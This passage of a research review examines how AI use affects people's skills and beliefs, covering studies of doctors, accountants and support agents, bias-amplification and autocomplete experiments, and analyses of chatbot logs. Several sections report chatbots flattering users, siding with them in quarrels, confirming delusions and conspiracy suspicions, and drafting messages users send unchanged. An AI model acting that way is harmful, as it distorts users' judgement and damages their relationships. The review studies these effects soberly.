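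The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a serious decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period, from 2021 to 2023. A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers tracked detection rates in both halves. The rate didn't decline in the rooms without AI, where doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved and weaker ones stayed much the same. However, doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, and that improvement could hide a small loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the findings,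 notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found large adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the tool may distract doctors with tiny growths that hardly matter. The hospital didn't assign patients at random, so the rooms may have received different kinds of patients. If the letter is right, though, the harm happens while the tool is on, so testing doctors without it would miss the problem.

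The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), compared 42 American veterans' facilities that received AI with 97 that had not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the tool and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. The study provides little evidence about deskilling itself, but any loss of skill was too small to cancel out the benefit. A hospital that always has the tool running might reasonably accept some deskilling in return for finding more adenomas. The trade-off would be worse for a doctor who later moves to a clinic without the tool.

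The colonoscopy studies justify concern about deskilling but don't establish that it happens. The Polish figure of six points, the best-known number in the debate, is probably too high an estimate of AI's effect on experienced doctors in general.

### Accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a Finnish company where accountants had to go back to doing a task by hand. The task involved calculating depreciation, which spreads the cost of a fixed asset, such as a building or machine, over the years a company uses it. Finnish rules allow a company to show one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another in its tax return, and the differences can accumulate for years. For over a decade, specialised software that did not use AI had calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms.

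In 2015 the company replaced the program with a general accounting system that left most of this work to people with spreadsheets. The accountants then found that they often didn't know how to calculate or report depreciation. They had also been unable to warn the company about what it would lose by switching. During the changeover, somebody dismissed as a "luxury feature" the function that allocated the differences in depreciation to individual assets, which the old program had always done without anyone noticing. The accountants discovered the omission at least a year later, when the balance sheet no longer matched.

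The evidence for this case is thin. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, only three of whom had used both systems. One of those three had never done the task by hand, so hers is a case of never-skilling rather than skill loss. Nobody tested the accountants before the program arrived or after it left, so how much they had forgotten is unknown. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, 2023) returns to the same company with 25 interviews, the last in 2020, and gives the period of use as seven years rather than more than ten.

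Besides forgetting what they had known, the accountants paid little attention in training seminars when the tax rules changed, because they knew that the supplier would update the program. One told the researchers that people could rely on the program to be correct without fully understanding what it did. An accountant who perfectly remembered how to do the work in 2005 would still have been out of date by 2015. The nurse could also fall out of date if she stopped following changes to drug guidance because her assistant already had them.

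Rinta-Kahila describes a vicious circle and compares it to relying on coffee instead of sleep. Coffee helps at once, so a tired person keeps going to bed late and needs more coffee the next day. Similarly, the program removed the pressure on the accountants to understand a difficult task, and the less they understood, the more they needed the program.

The employees recovered by studying the regulations, copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet, and checking their calculations against its records, which they could still open. They wrote manuals for one another and took courses, and the company paid the program's supplier to help with the hardest cases. Their manager thought they now understood the work better and were more likely to notice a wrong number. He still wanted the automation back because the manual work took so much time that it threatened the firm's profits.

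This recovery depended on knowledge that had survived in the old records and among the supplier's staff. As with Rietveld and Kiverstein's "form of life", a group that loses a skill can still recover it while another group keeps it. Relearning would have been much harder if every company had used the same program for thirty years and the supplier's own experts had retired.

### Drivers and pilots

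Satellite navigation and automatic flight are much older than AI assistants. In Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Rinta-Kahila gives GPS as an example of a technology that has already eroded a skill. Researchers have linked heavy use of satellite navigation to poorer memory for routes. But people with a bad sense of direction also have more reason to use it, so simple comparisons between drivers can exaggerate the effect.

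Flying is the more useful comparison, because pilots still need the skill when the automation fails. In simulators, airline pilots who seldom fly by hand have tended to keep most of their skill at controlling the aircraft, but they have had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Similarly, the accountants could still use a spreadsheet but no longer knew which calculations the task required.

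Airlines require pilots to train regularly in simulators, including for failures they may never meet in service. In iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila names pilots among the people whose skills society probably needs to maintain. Hospitals could similarly schedule some colonoscopies without AI, but the Polish doctors had many days without it and their detection rate still fell. Practice without AI may not be enough unless someone checks the results and tells doctors what they missed.

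### Support agents who kept what they learned

The best evidence that people can learn from AI at work comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations with customers. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

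Newer and less skilled agents gained most, in both speed and quality. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, the productivity of the least skilled fifth rose by up to 35%. The developers had trained the system on successful conversations, so its suggestions passed on some of what the best agents did. The best agents gained almost nothing, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

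The system occasionally failed without warning, leaving everyone to work without suggestions. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains during these failures. If they had merely been copying suggestions, their performance should have fallen back to where it started. The failures were unplanned, so managers couldn't have saved the easy customers for those hours.

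Tsipursky rightly calls this evidence suggestive. It comes from one type of work at one company, and an outage shows how people cope with an interruption, not how they would perform after a year without the assistant. It is also better evidence about learning than about deskilling, since most of the agents who benefited had little skill to lose. The experienced agents are more comparable to the Polish doctors, and an average across the whole workforce could hide a decline among experienced agents.

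These agents learned from AI, but the students with unrestricted chatbots in the Turkish school did not. Tsipursky suggests this is because an agent reads a proposed reply, perhaps changes it, and then sees how the customer reacts. A student who copies the answer to a maths problem gets no such feedback. The agents may also have learned because the assistant only proposed sentences, so they still had to understand the complaint and decide what to send. If a later version handled easy complaints from start to finish, new agents would lose the conversations in which they now learn.

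Trainee doctors may also benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors. Rinta-Kahila is more pessimistic about programmers, accountants and lawyers, and tells Lenharo that AI may take over the basic tasks beginners used to learn from. Studies of existing staff can't detect this, because it most affects people whom companies never hire or never train.

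The support desk also shows the user-training loop on a small scale. Its assistant learned from the company's best agents and then influenced how they wrote. A new version trained on their later conversations would learn partly from the old version's suggestions. That could spread good habits further, but it could also gradually remove the differences that made the best agents worth copying.

### What workers fear

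Lenharo cites a survey of American health-care workers, published in June 2026, in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey doesn't show that these workers had lost skills, since a doctor who has lost none might still worry because a colleague has become careless or because of a newspaper article about the Polish study.

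People also have trouble noticing their own decline while a tool is working well. The Finnish accountants had no reason to suspect a problem until the program was gone, and a survey in 2014 might have found them confident. So how much people worry about deskilling doesn't show how common it is.

Surveys could still help if they asked about things workers can report accurately, such as when they last did a task without AI and whether their employer gives them time to practise. Researchers could then test people who had gone a month, six months or two years without doing the task without AI. Comparing their results would start to show how quickly the skill fades, which none of the studies of doctors, accountants or support agents has measured.

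## Experiments on belief, judgement and expression

Using an AI system can change people's opinions even if they lose no skills. Researchers have looked for three effects, which are easy to confuse. People may adopt an opinion from the system, check claims less carefully, or come to write and think more like its other users.

Suppose the nurse asks her assistant whether schools should ban phones. To find out whether she has adopted its opinion, researchers would ask for hers afterwards and compare it with the opinions of people who had no assistant, or one that leaned the other way. To find out whether she checks less, they would need questions with right answers, so they could measure how often she accepts wrong answers and how sure of them she is. Researchers who want to know whether people's answers are becoming more alike have to collect answers from many people and measure how much they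 differ, and the answers can become more alike even as each one improves.

### How a small bias grew

Glickman and Sharot (2024) reproduced part of the user-training loop on a small scale in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

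The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. It labelled 65% of new sets of faces "more sad". When they trained the same program on the correct answers, it was right 96% of the time, so the bias came from the people.

The program's bias grew because people's answers were inconsistent. They were right only 63% of the time, and a program that can't predict an answer from the faces does best by guessing whichever answer is more common. To test this explanation, Glickman and Sharot trained a copy of the program on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". That copy answered "more sad" every time. When they trained the program on correct answers with 3% of them switched, its bias stayed at 3%.

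Next, 50 new people did the task, first alone and then with the program. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the program, they gave their own answer to each set, saw the program's answer and could then switch. They switched in about a third of the cases where the program disagreed. The answers they gave before seeing the program's also drifted towards "more sad", reaching 61% by the last of six blocks. This was a bias of about eleven points, compared with three in the original group.

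Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the program, and the bias didn't grow. They also ran two versions in which they misled participants about the source of the answers.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose answers they thought they were | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's | A program's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The program's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
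| People's | A program's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People's | A person's | 51.5% on average | No significant rise |

The program's answers were more influential than people's, and answers had more influence when participants believed a program had produced them. The effect of this belief could change as AI's reputation changes.

People can amplify one another's biases, and the bottom row doesn't rule this out. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues found that passing decisions through a social network amplified biases that came from people's motives. The effect of human influence seems to depend on the task and on who sees whose answers.

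In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One program's estimates were about 25 percentage points too high on average. While people worked with it, their own estimates rose from 0.6 points too high to 2.7. Another program was always correct, and it cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally.

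A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. Participants picked a White man from six faces as the probable financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the rate went from 28% to 27%.

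People can follow a biased system without absorbing its bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system favoured whichever racial group it favoured. They may have deferred to its recommendations without any lasting change in their own judgement. In the face and dot experiments, however, people answered before they saw the program's answer, so copying can't explain the drift in their answers.

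Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second program on the newly biased answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have kept growing. It might well have levelled off, because both groups that worked alone lost most of their initial bias with practice.

### Opinions picked up while writing

A writing assistant can influence people by suggesting how their next sentence might end, even if it never states a view. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student at Cornell. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant biased for or against social media were twice as likely as people writing without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that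 opinion.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A survey after the task found that people's attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them hadn't noticed that the assistant was biased.

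Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in people's opinions. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because people end up writing the biased view themselves. This may be an effect psychologists have long known, that arguing for a position can make people more sympathetic to it.

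These assistants took a side because the researchers told them to. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which also uses an openly opinionated assistant, defends the method as an extreme case that makes the process easier to observe. It points out that even a neutral assistant has to suggest some arguments and examples rather than others.

Ordinary models can introduce a slant too. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers gave nine language models a balanced sample of human-written posts for and against various proposals, and had the models write social media posts based on them. The new posts tended to be more favourable to the proposals than the originals, although the original writers' opinions hadn't changed. A developer who later trained a model on such posts would be using opinions that the people posting them didn't quite hold. Readers may also get a false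 impression of the person behind the post. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates this problem.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Flattery works differently, because the chatbot approves of an opinion the person already holds. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common this is. They gave 11 models descriptions of quarrels from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

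In another experiment, 800 people each described a real quarrel they had had and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved. People who talked to the flattering version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. The effects were larger among 1,605 people who only imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply. In letters to the other person, 50% of the flattered participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

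People rated the chatbot that had this effect on them 6 to 9% more trustworthy and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Training on such ratings could therefore make later chatbots more flattering.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the one-point gap could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

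*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief chats with flattering models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chats with models that challenged them had the opposite effect. People considered the flattering models unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models, which were not told to flatter or challenge, had no effect on attitudes in these experiments.

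In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or had no chatbot. The neutral chatbot set out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. People with the flattering chatbot were more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one. They also didn't become less humble about what they knew. This suggests that part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found may have come from their disapproving chatbot.

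The flattering chatbot changed people's relationships more than their opinions. By the end of the three weeks, people were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as before, but rated their satisfaction with that contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference is small. It would matter if it kept growing, but nobody has tested whether it does.

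In a separate experiment, people who had a single flattering chat then expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through. This may be the more worrying result for the nurse, because she is less likely to ask her old colleague if the question already feels settled, and the colleague might have told her that she was being unfair to her son.

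### Why agreement can look like evidence

People need not be lazy or vain to accept too much from a flattering chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a perfectly rational person could make the same mistake by assuming that the chatbot picks its examples independently of what they have told it.

Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. The real rule is "three even numbers", but she guesses "even numbers going up by two". After each new example, she should update the odds of her guess against the real rule as follows:

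new odds = old odds × (chance of the example under her guess / chance of the example under the real rule)

If the numbers go no higher than 20, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, but only 8 that go up by two. The chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. She treats this example as random, which would give it a chance of 1 in 8 under her guess and 1 in 1,000 under the real rule, any three even numbers. She therefore multiplies the odds on her guess by 125, and a second example like it multiplies them by 125 again. Yet she has learned nothing, because the chatbot chose both examples to fit her guess. A random example such as 14, 2, 8 would have ruled her guess out.

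Batista and Griffiths gave this task to 557 people, who saw three sets of numbers and stated a rule after each. Among people who got random examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who got examples from GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which to give. The rate was similar, at 8.4%, when the chatbot was instructed to confirm people's guesses, and both versions inflated people's confidence to a similar degree. More people dropped out of the random group, but even if all the dropouts had failed, about a quarter of that group would still have found the rule.

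The task makes checking harder than it usually is. In the classic version, people propose their own numbers and learn whether they fit the rule, but here they depended on what the chatbot showed them. The nurse can look up a drug in a reference book, so the result applies best to questions for which she has no other source or thinks she doesn't need one.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found a similar pattern when novices used chatbots to solve problems. A less flattering chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a highly flattering one did.

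### When AI improved people's judgement

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test of whether flattering advice distorts decisions, and found that on average it didn't push people further in the direction they already leaned. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten of thirty decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how likely an event was. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one.

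The chatbot flattered people by giving 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, and was about as flattering as the average of 102 other models. But among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. On questions with a right answer, the chatbot made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to move people's views further apart.

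A second version, told to flatter more, brought people together less but still didn't drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts that come with it. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less, which fits this explanation.

Participants also found the extra flattery less useful and less enjoyable, whereas people in the quarrel experiments preferred the flattering chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it, so people may like agreement only up to a point that current chatbots have already reached. The subject probably matters too, since few people care as much about being right in an investment task as in a family quarrel.

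AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. In an experiment published in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, Americans who believed a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to a chatbot, which replied with specific counter-evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average. Cheng and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that AI is persuasive. But Costello's team had instructed the chatbot to argue back. Believers who use an ordinary chatbot at home have not given it that instruction, and may stop using one that keeps disagreeing with them.

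### Do people become more alike?

Conlon and Schwardmann's result is also consistent with a less encouraging possibility, that AI makes people more alike. If two people who disagree both move towards what the chatbot says, they end up closer together. That is an improvement when the question has a right answer, but nobody can say whether it is one when the question is how much to give a stranger.

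Experiments on writing provide more direct evidence of sameness. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported that writers who got story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but that were more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a reason to use AI, even though it made the collection less varied. In an experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, people wrote essays with one of two language models. The essays became more alike only with the model trained on human feedback. The difference came mainly from the sentences the model supplied, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as before, so the people may not have changed.

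Groups that mix people and AI may keep more variety than groups of AI alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of participants revised one another's stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while those that included people balanced creativity and diversity better. Outside the laboratory, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages to chatbots.

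In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) predicts that variety will fall at first and novelty will later rise. Language models favour common phrasings and ideas, and users accept them because they are fluent and take no effort. But once specialists in different fields describe their work in the same standard terms, they can borrow from one another more easily. In one example, a team working on Alzheimer's disease notices that an AI-generated compound shares a feature with one for cancer, and combines the two. Ghafouri compares this to the printing press, which standardised texts and so gave the Scientific Revolution a shared foundation.

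The predicted recovery in novelty depends on people selecting and reworking what AI gives them instead of accepting it as is. This makes the prediction hard to refute, because if novelty never rises, one can always say that people were too passive. A fair test would follow people who rework AI drafts and people who accept them over several years, and see whether only the first group produces more new combinations. Experiments support the earlier fall in novelty, but the later rise is so far a conjecture because Ghafouri offers a framework without such data.

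### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured people within minutes, so some of the effects could be gone by the next day. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed attitudes after the writing task, and Cheng and colleagues asked what people intended to do about a quarrel, not what they did. Glickman and Sharot say it is an open question whether the bias they found lasts.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer, but those people were still using their chatbots, so the results don't show what happens after someone stops. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and lasted, but didn't clearly grow. Of the reactions people reported after each session, only the feeling that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks.

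The best evidence of a lasting change in belief involves a change for the better. The people who had argued with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory still believed in it less two months after a single conversation. They had heard specific facts that they could remember and repeat to themselves. A bias in judging facial expressions comes with no such facts, so it may fade faster.

One small study tested whether people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using ChatGPT. In *When ChatGPT Is Gone* (2024), Qinghan Liu and colleagues gave 61 students creative tasks over several days and let some of the students use ChatGPT. Those students did better while they had it. When they later worked without it, including after thirty days, their advantage was gone, but their ideas were still more alike than those of the other students. With so few students, the result could easily fail to replicate.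 If it holds up, even text that people write entirely by themselves will carry the influence of earlier AI systems, and developers won't be able to remove that influence by filtering out machine-written text.

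## What records of chatbot use show

Companies that run chatbots have records of many millions of conversations in which people were using them for their own purposes. Unlike the experiments, these records can show how common a pattern is, which subjects it comes up in and whether it is growing.

Records of chatbot use can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A log of a nurse's conversations would include her question about her son, but not that she had stopped calling an old colleague. It would contain nothing about her neighbour who doesn't own a smartphone, although researchers would need people like him for comparison. Someone who tried a chatbot once, disliked it and left would barely appear in the records.

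Asking people directly can reveal some of what logs miss. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who depend on chatbots, one participant said they learned less because they had AI do their schoolwork. Another consulted chatbots instead of people they knew. In a log, both participants' chats might look like ordinary requests for help. But these participants were judging how their lives would have gone without AI, which they couldn't observe.

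### Rare cases in a very large number of conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had AI models read them to protect users' privacy. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three forms of disempowerment potential, and looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The table combines their results with the rate of severe action cases from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

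| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Conversations rated severe | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

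The last column also counts cases with only moderate potential, which is why the figure for actions is higher than the one beside it.

Sharma and colleagues consider a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. If severe cases involving beliefs were as common as they found with Claude, at 0.076% of conversations, there would be about 76,000 a day. The rate for a real chatbot could differ, because chatbots vary in how they behave and who uses them.

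The 76,000 are also conversations, not people. Severe cases are almost certainly not spread evenly, but if they were, someone who has five conversations a day, or 1,825 a year, would have one or two severe ones a year. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it doesn't show whether many people have one such conversation or a few people have them every night. A company might respond to the first problem by changing how its chatbot answers everyone, and to the second by finding the people in trouble.

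The exact rates are uncertain because the raters were AI models. When Sharma and colleagues compared the stronger model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of each other on a four-level scale, but this counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. Small errors also matter more because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first model also discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on, which could make the rates too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

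### Where the risk is concentrated

The differences between subjects are large enough that even considerable error in the estimates would not erase them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, as did about 5% of those about health and about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the rate for someone who, like the nurse in the evenings, mostly asks about her family.

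Anthropic stresses in its summary of the research that the assistant's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may well be true, but the study measured only how often conversations risked distorting something, so its results don't show how often they helped people.

When a conversation risked distorting beliefs, the assistant usually agreed with a suspicion the user brought and seldom invented the false idea itself. Most commonly, the suspicion was about what another person thought or felt. In some of the worst cases, the assistant spent dozens of messages treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy against the user. When a conversation risked distorting actions, the assistant usually wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which the user seemed to send unchanged.

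Some users apparently acted on what they had come to believe by ending relationships, cancelling subscriptions or preparing public announcements. Others sent a message the assistant had written and came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret, presumably because they still held it. People who regret sending a message may also never tell the assistant, so there are probably more harmful cases than those with visible signs.

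Even these cases don't prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Someone who already suspects that his neighbours are following him might have become more certain without the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examined the records of very heavy users, has a similar problem. After a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or romantic messages may be more likely in conversations that would have been long anyway.

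In their quarrel experiments, Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing who got the flattering chatbot. But the logs contain far longer and more extreme versions of the same behaviour, and nobody could ethically assign people to those. The extreme versions plausibly do more damage, but neither kind of study can measure how much more.

### Why such conversations became more common

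The rise in disempowerment potential between late 2024 and late 2025 was measured in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps other conversations for only a limited time. The share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose fastest around June 2025 but stayed below 10%.

People had started asking about more personal subjects, which may explain part of the rise but not all of it, because the rate also rose within the six riskiest subjects. New models may also have contributed. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, shortly before the steepest part of the rise. However, the rise took several months, and Sharma and colleagues would have expected a more sudden jump if the new models were the only cause.

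The rise may also come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 500 of them because the assistant failed at a task, and 20 of the 1,000 (2%) have disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the failures to 100, users rate only 600 conversations. The number with disempowerment potential is still 20, but their share rises to 3.3%.

Finally, people may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude the longer they used it. Only this explanation would mean that AI use had changed the users. Testing it would require following the same people from month to month, which Sharma and colleagues could not do.

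### Do individual users change?

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed the same roughly 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, from April to September 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62% of all tasks to 49%, and requests to write something rose from 6% to 12%. These totals alone don't show whether individual users were learning to hand over more of their work.

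Most individuals hardly changed. The overall figures changed mainly because people who joined later had different habits. A typical user's sentences got 6 to 10% longer, about a third of the change across the whole population. People who would become heavy users already behaved differently in their first few conversations. The rise in the Claude data could have the same cause, without any individual user becoming more dependent.

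This is good evidence that using a chatbot doesn't quickly transform how people use it, but much weaker evidence that people themselves stay the same, because the study recorded only things like task type, subject and sentence length. The nurse could ask for the same kind of letter every day for two years while losing the ability to write one, and her log would show no change. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that changes in opposite directions would also cancel out.

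People's phrasing seems to settle just as quickly. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models by people who got free access in return for permission to publish what they wrote. They separated each opening request into the task and the wording around it, such as "can you help me". By their twentieth conversation, regular users had tried about 14 kinds of task on average, but only three or four ways of asking. Users didn't drift towards a common style, which is evidence against at least one way chatbots might make people more alike.

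For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which together ran from December 2022 to January 2026. From May 2024 to mid-2025, the share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from about 40% to nearly 70%, but companionship made up only 9% of the average participant's exchanges, up from 6%. Participants also raised a wider range of subjects. Over the whole period, the share of conversations in which someone took up a suggestion from ChatGPT about what to do or discuss next grew from about 11% to almost 50%.

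But ChatGPT also changed in May 2024, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model with better voice conversation. After that, the share of messages in which ChatGPT sounded human, for example by claiming to be glad, roughly doubled to 60%. The equivalent share of participants' messages stayed between 20 and 30%.

Much of the growth in accepted suggestions could come from ChatGPT making more of them, rather than from users becoming more compliant. ChatGPT made a suggestion in about 43% of exchanges, and people accepted one in 18% of exchanges, so they accepted roughly four suggestions in ten. If that rate stayed constant while ChatGPT went from making few suggestions to making one in every conversation, the share of conversations with an accepted suggestion would rise to about four in ten.

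The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Copilot in 2024 was mostly a search tool, and its heaviest users made slightly less small talk over time, so heavy chatbot use doesn't automatically lead to growing companionship. Karnam and colleagues also included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use, which excludes anyone who lost interest early.

Both studies cover only what happens within conversations. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) links how people behave with an AI system to how well they later do a task alone. Measuring this repeatedly, with long histories like those Karnam and colleagues used, would show whether people whose conversations change also change in ability.

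### Are users' ideas becoming less varied?

Lock-in is a state in which a belief or value dominates a population and contrary evidence no longer shifts it. Qiu and colleagues prove in a mathematical model that a feedback loop between users and AI training can lock in a false belief. They also looked for early signs of lock-in in WildChat, using a version with 837,989 chatbot conversations from 167,062 users over about a year.

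They began by having a language model extract more than five million concepts from the conversations. They arranged these in a tree, with broad groups near the trunk and specific ideas at the tips. In such a tree, euthanasia and abortion might share a small branch about medical ethics, while euthanasia and import tariffs might meet only at the trunk. To measure diversity, they picked pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that held both:

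diversity = 1 − log(*r*) / log(*T*)

Here *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and *r* is the average of *T* divided by the size of the shared branch. In a tree with a million concepts, if every pair meets only at the trunk, *r* is 1 and diversity is 1. If every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, *r* is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. If all messages contain the same single concept, diversity is 0. The main analysis covered only value-laden concepts, meaning those about morality, politics or religion.

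Overall, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5, the older and cheaper model. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups.

They then tested whether the trend's slope changed when WildChat switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences, such as a changing mix of users, should alter the trend gradually, so a sudden change of slope on the day of a switch suggests that the switch contributed to it. On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three switches they could test. For one of the three, other measures of diversity gave weak or contrary results.

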